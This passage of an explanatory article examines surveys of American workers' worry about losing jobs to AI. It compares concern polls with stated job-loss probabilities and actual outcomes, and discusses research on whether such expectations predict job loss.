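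RAISE US has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A large estimate supports the case for its programs, while its partners might prefer to hear that AI isn't causing layoffs. These interests don't make the estimate wrong, and the Stanford economists also traced the decline among young workers to hiring.

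### Losing a job and not getting one

Employment can fall without layoffs. If 150 people leave a company of 1,000 in a year and it hires only 100, it ends the year with 950 employees. Because the company dismissed nobody, it has no layoffs to announce, and no one can say that AI took their job. Applicants lose out instead, without learning that the position would once have existed.

This matters for the Reuters/Ipsos poll because Ipsos asked whether AI would put someone "out of work", which most naturally means losing a job they already have. A 22-year-old who sends out 200 applications without success hasn't been put out of work in that sense, but their parents might still have answered "very concerned" with them in mind, particularly if they live together. Other parents who were just as worried may have taken the question literally and answered "not very concerned". The published results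 don't show how respondents read the question.

If the harm so far comes mostly from reduced hiring, many of the employed people among the 53% were worried about job losses, which have been fairly uncommon, and the question didn't clearly cover hiring. Generation Z respondents to Quinnipiac's poll were far more concerned about job opportunities than about their own jobs, which fits the employment data better.

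The two kinds of harm are connected, however, because people laid off for other reasons may stay unemployed longer if AI has reduced hiring. Workers therefore have reason to be concerned even if their employer has no plans to replace anyone with AI.

### What workers reported

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, asked workers directly. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 employed adults for him from July 30 to August 4, 2026, and he described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). All three questions covered the period since 2023:

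| What workers were asked | Yes |
|---|---|
| Whether they had "lost a job due to AI", for example because it automated their tasks | about 3% |
| Whether they had "landed a new job that did not previously exist" before AI, such as AI data labeler | about 6% |
| Whether they had received a promotion or advancement they believed "was related to AI" | about 9% |

About 95% said they hadn't lost a job to AI. Another 3% to 4% weren't sure, roughly the same share as said yes. Dixon points out that workers often can't know why they lost a job, since an employer may give a false reason or none.

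If 3% of the country's roughly 166 million employed people had lost a job to AI, that would be about 5 million people, more than twenty times all the AI-attributed cuts that Challenger has recorded since 2023. Unannounced layoffs could account for some of the difference. So could survey error, because 3% of this sample is only about 38 people. If 3% of respondents had chosen at random between "yes", "no" and "not sure", they would have supplied a third of the yes answers. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, which is a weakness when measuring rare experiences.

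The 3% figure could also be too low, because everyone in the sample had a job. The sample includes people who lost a job to AI and found another but misses those still looking. By a rough calculation, if one in ten of the country's 6.9 million unemployed had lost a job to AI, adding them would raise the figure to about 3.3%. If half had, it would be almost 5%. Including people who lost a job to AI and have given up looking would raise it further. People who have never had a job wouldn't affect it, because the question was about losing one.

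*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) emphasizes that three times as many workers reported a promotion because of AI as reported losing a job to it. This comparison makes AI's effect on workers look better than it is, because people who get promoted usually still have a job and can appear in the sample, while people who lose one appear only after they are rehired. A promotion also doesn't make up for someone else's lost income. According to the blog, Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, paid for the survey with college funds and runs a consultancy in responsible AI. The results haven't been peer reviewed.

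Even with these problems, the survey suggests that most people concerned about household jobs live in homes where nobody has lost one to AI. If 3% of workers have lost a job to AI since 2023, and every home had two workers whose losses were unrelated, about 6% of homes would have had such a loss. At least 47 of the 53 percentage points of concern would then have come from people in the other homes.

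## Whether worry predicts job loss, and what changes it

Workers who say they are likely to lose their job lose it more often than other workers, but as a group they expect more job losses than happen. Researchers found this by asking workers for the percent chance that they would lose their job within a year, then checking who did. For the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Ipsos asked people how concerned they were and interviewed them only once.

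### A percent chance instead of a level of concern

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked for such a percentage every month since late 2012 in its Survey of Consumer Expectations. About 1,300 household heads take part online, each for up to a year, and those with a job say how likely they are to lose it in the next 12 months. Their average answer in May 2026 was 15.1%, according to *Household Financial Outlook Deteriorates; Short-Term Inflation Expectations Decline* (2026), which the bank published on June 8, the day Ipsos finished interviewing. In June the average was 14.1%, according to *Short- and Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Increase, Gas Price Growth Expectations Fall* (2026).

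| 2026 | Average chance of losing own job within 12 months | Average chance that U.S. unemployment will be higher in a year |
|---|---|---|
| May | 15.1% | 43.2% |
| June | 14.1% | 41.7% |
| October | 13.9% | 45.3% |
| November | 15.4% | 41.8% |

The October figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026) and the November figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Inflation Expectations Cool as Perceived Job-Loss Risk Rises* (2026).

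The 14.1% is an average chance, not a share of people. It would be the same if every worker answered 14.1%, or if about 28% of workers answered 50% and the rest answered zero. It also covers job loss for any reason, including a factory closing or a quarrel with the boss.

November's 15.4% was the highest figure since March 2025, but a rise of 1.5 points in one month is weak evidence of a change in mood. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and 900 of the respondents have a job, both plausible figures, the margin of error for a change between two months is about 1.8 points, though the true margin is smaller because many of the same people answer in consecutive months.

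People's views of their own job and of the national job market can move in opposite directions. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*, reported for Reuters that in October the average chance people gave to a rise in unemployment was the highest since April 2020, but they still rated the risk to their own job as relatively low. In November they became more pessimistic about their own job and less pessimistic about national unemployment.

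In June 2026, workers apparently thought they were no more likely to lose their job within a year than workers had thought before ChatGPT existed, even though employers had just attributed a record number of job cuts to AI. In *Expectations Data, Labor Market and Job Search*, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2022) analyzed the same survey for 2013 to 2020 and found that workers put their chance of losing their job within a year at 14.8% on average. The comparison is approximate because they used only workers aged 20 to 65 who had answered three follow-up surveys.

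Yet fear of AI in particular had grown among participants in the New York Fed's survey. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added questions about AI to that survey in December 2024 and December 2025. The share of workers concerned about losing their job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%, according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026). In December 2025, 60% expected AI-related layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry.

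The two trends are compatible. If AI led one worker in ten to raise their answer by 10 points, the average would rise by only 1 point, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation. Some workers may also worry more about AI but less about a recession, leaving their answer about the same. Others may expect AI to threaten their job in five years but not in the next 12 months.

### Whether workers who expect to lose their job do

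*Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior* (Stephens, 2003) was an early study of this question. It used data from the Health and Retirement Study, which follows Americans over 50 and their spouses and interviews them every two years. The paper compared the chance of job loss that workers stated in one interview with whether they later lost their jobs. Workers who gave higher chances lost their jobs more often, even after accounting for demographic traits known to be linked to job loss. They therefore knew something about their own risk that couldn't be predicted from those traits.

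They might have known that their employer had lost a big customer, or that a new manager wanted to shrink their department. Older workers may be better at reading such signs than people in their first job, so the result might be weaker for the young workers who feature in most studies of AI and employment.

Later research in other countries supports the finding. Hartmann and Leth-Petersen (2024), in *Subjective unemployment expectations and (self-)insurance*, linked Danish survey answers to administrative records and found that workers' expectations helped predict who would become unemployed. Records are a good check because they don't depend on people remembering that they were unemployed or answering another survey after losing a job.

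But workers usually expect too much job loss. Mueller and Spinnewijn couldn't observe a full year for everyone, because people leave the New York Fed's panel after 12 months. They measured the share of workers who stopped being employed within three months, 2.7%, and calculated what it would amount to over a year if the risk stayed the same:

1 − (1 − 0.027)⁴ = 0.10

Unrounded figures gave 10.3%, compared with the 14.8% that workers expected. The Reserve Bank of Australia published a similar finding in *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021). Australian workers overestimated their risk whether they thought it was low or high, and people resigning before they could be dismissed didn't explain the difference.

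Workers who gave higher percentages did lose their jobs more often in Mueller and Spinnewijn's data, but the differences in actual job loss were smaller than the differences in the answers. An invented example shows how workers can be informative about their own risk and still exaggerate it. Some people answer "50%" when they mean that they have no idea, so suppose that 100 workers out of 1,000 do this:

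| Workers | Number | True chance of losing job | Answer | Number who lose job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and know it | 800 | 5% | 5% | 40 |
| Safe, but have no idea | 100 | 5% | 50% | 5 |
| At risk, and know it | 100 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 9.5% | 14% (average) | 95 |

The average answer is 14%, but only 9.5% of workers lose their job, which is close to the real pattern. Of the 200 workers who answered 50%, 55 lose their job. Their rate of 27.5% is far below their answer but far above the 5% among the other workers. Random mistakes can also raise the average, since someone with almost no risk can overstate it by a lot but understate it only slightly.

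The way Mueller and Spinnewijn measured job loss could also help explain why actual losses varied less than the answers did. Their method misses people who received notice and started a new job before the old one ended, and it includes some people who left voluntarily. The yearly figure would also be wrong if people's risk changed much from one quarter to the next. Mueller and Spinnewijn therefore caution against treating the smaller variation in actual losses as evidence that workers' expectations are irrational.

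Workers' expectations have predicted job loss least well when conditions changed suddenly. In 2020 the average stated chance of job loss barely moved, although the pandemic caused unprecedented job losses. People who answered in January and February could not have foreseen the layoffs of March and April. The Australian researchers, however, found that workers overestimated job loss, particularly in downturns. The difference may be that an ordinary recession is in the news for months while most people keep their jobs, whereas the 2020 layoffs came almost at once. News about AI and jobs has so far resembled a slow recession more than a pandemic, which would make workers more likely to overestimate job loss, though a sudden improvement in what AI can do might catch them by surprise.

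New York Fed economists returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Can Workers Predict Job Finding and Job Loss?* (Audoly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared expectations in the bank's survey with actual rates of job finding and job loss in the government's Current Population Survey. The comparison can test whether workers as a group are too pessimistic. Because the two surveys interview different people, it can't show whether the worried workers are the ones who lose their jobs, which would require following the same people over time.

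### What this means for the 53%

The 53% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll may be more likely than other people to lose work, but studies of people's stated chances of job loss can't establish that.

Researchers can check workers' estimates of their chance of losing their job against what happens. If 1,000 workers each say 20% and 100 of them lose their job, they were too pessimistic by 10 points. An answer of "somewhat concerned" doesn't correspond to any number of job losses, and it also depends on how bad losing the job would be. If people's concern mostly reflects the consequences, it could predict hardship after a layoff better than it predicts the layoff.

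Respondents also know less about other people's jobs than about their own. In the studies above, workers assessed their own risk, and knowing their own workplace probably helped them. Someone worried about a spouse's job has that information only secondhand. Even a worker who can tell that sales are falling may not know what next year's AI software will be able to do, or whether the head office plans to buy it.

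In the Boston Fed's survey, the workers most worried about losing their jobs were those who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive. Workers who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed were among the least likely to fear for their jobs. The economists suggest that people who strongly disagreed have jobs in which AI is hard to use, while those in the middle use it for some tasks without becoming more productive. This is a reasonable interpretation, but some people may have answered neutrally because they are unsure about AI, including what it will do to their job.

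Even if concern predicts job loss, most workers who are concerned will keep their jobs in any given year. Suppose 10% of workers lose their jobs in a year, half of all workers are concerned, and concerned workers face twice the risk of the others. Then 13.3% of concerned workers would lose their jobs, compared with 6.7% of the rest. Concern would be a useful predictor in this case, but about 87% of concerned workers would still keep their jobs that year.

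Ipsos could test the prediction directly by asking the June respondents in June 2027 whether they had lost a job, since many will still belong to KnowledgePanel. If 2,700 of those still on the panel had been employed and half of these had been concerned, a difference between job-loss rates of 13.3% and 6.7% in the two groups would be three times its margin of error. Ipsos would have to allow for people who had left the panel, perhaps because they had lost a job.

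Testing whether concern predicts losing a job *to AI* would be much harder. In the YouGov survey for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, about 3% of workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, or roughly 1% a year. Among 2,700 workers, that would be 27 people a year. If 18 of them had been concerned and 9 had not, the concerned group would have had twice the risk, but chance could still explain the difference. A convincing test would need several times as many workers or several more years. Researchers would also have to rely on workers' own explanations of why they lost their jobs, and people who had already been worried about AI might be quicker to blame it.

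Worry can also affect whether someone loses their job. A bookkeeper who expects to be replaced might retrain as a nurse and never be laid off. A follow-up survey would count the worry as unfounded, although it may have prevented a job loss.

### Worry and household finances

The Boston Fed found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were more likely than others to expect their saving rate to fall over the next year. Economists would normally expect people who fear losing their income to save more. Among all workers, 21% expected in December 2025 to save a smaller share of their earnings, up from 11% a year before.

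The most likely reason is that many worried workers were already short of money. Among people who could no longer afford what they had bought a year earlier, those who also feared losing their job to AI were twice as likely as the others to expect to save less. The Boston Fed's economists conclude that the two worries reinforce each other. But they only surveyed people, and an insecure job might have caused both worries. Their figures for small groups are also unreliable. For example, they report that the share of workers with doctorates who feared for their job rose from zero to 14%, but if the survey included 40 such workers, 14% would be only five or six people.

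This is some evidence that the cost of living contributed to the 53%. More comes from Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, which reported in May 2026 that food insecurity had risen markedly, especially among people with low incomes, less education or young children. The same groups had become more pessimistic, and their expectations of finding a job had fallen sharply.

Expecting a job loss doesn't seem to soften its effects much either. Stephens found that households cut their spending significantly when someone lost a job, and found little evidence that those who had expected it cut less. In Australia, households reduced their spending by about 9% on average when a member became unemployed. A warning may not help someone who has no money to save, and workers whose fears of job loss are usually wrong may reasonably hesitate to cut back in advance.

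### What experiments can add

In February 2024, New York Fed economists found that the relatively few Americans who had used generative AI were more pessimistic than others about its effects on jobs and inequality. As with Gallup's frequent AI users, using it might have alarmed them, or their jobs might have made them nervous already. Surveys that follow people over time can show which came first, but not that the first caused the second.

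A randomized experiment can separate these explanations. Suppose researchers pick 1,000 people at random to read an article about AI replacing workers, while another 1,000 read about something else. If 58% of the first group and 53% of the second then say they are concerned, the 5-point difference is slightly larger than its margin of error of 4.4 points. Apart from chance, the groups differed only in what they read, so the article probably caused the difference. Mueller and Spinnewijn recommend experiments of this sort, with questions about beliefs and behavior before and after, because beliefs and behavior affect each other.

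Two studies from before ChatGPT's release came to different conclusions about whether such information affects politics. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh surveyed American workers and gave some of them information about the probability of losing a job to automation. The information affected their support for redistribution and their intentions to join a union. Workers who were more afraid also tended to plan to retrain or change occupation, but that was a correlation.

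In three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), the political scientist Baobao Zhang had American workers read about the present and future effects of automation. They became more convinced that it threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change, perhaps because they already had firm views or didn't see how the policies would help. Golin and Rauh gave people information about the probability of losing a job, which may have felt more personal than a threat to American jobs in general.

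Lehner, Talesara and Wickard (2025), in *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk*, studied unemployed people in Austria by combining a survey and an experiment with official records. Some firms there consistently laid people off much more often than others. Job seekers believed that past layoffs predicted future ones and preferred firms with fewer of them, but they were often wrong about which firms those were. The study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that a worker might learn more from an employer's layoff record than from another national forecast of how many jobs AI will replace.

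Experiments in which participants read articles also have limits. Researchers usually ask their questions within minutes of the reading, and the effect they measure may be gone within days. Participants may also guess what the study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. And few people would choose to read the text in ordinary life, where they can skip an alarming story or read a reassuring one next to it.

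Prior news coverage makes the results harder to interpret. By June 2026 most Americans had probably heard that AI might take jobs, so the people assigned to read about something else had probably heard it too. An experiment that found no effect then would show that one more article made little difference, but years of such articles could still have made people afraid. An effect of 5 points from one article also doesn't mean that ten articles would produce an effect of 50.

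The older experiments also presented a different technology. A factory worker who read about robots in 2019 could picture a machine on an assembly line, while an accountant in 2026 may have already seen a chatbot do part of the job. Reading about a threat might have less effect on someone who has already seen it, or more effect because the claim is easier to believe. Researchers could test this by assigning some workers to read about AI and others to try it on their own tasks, then asking both groups a few months later how likely they are to lose their jobs.
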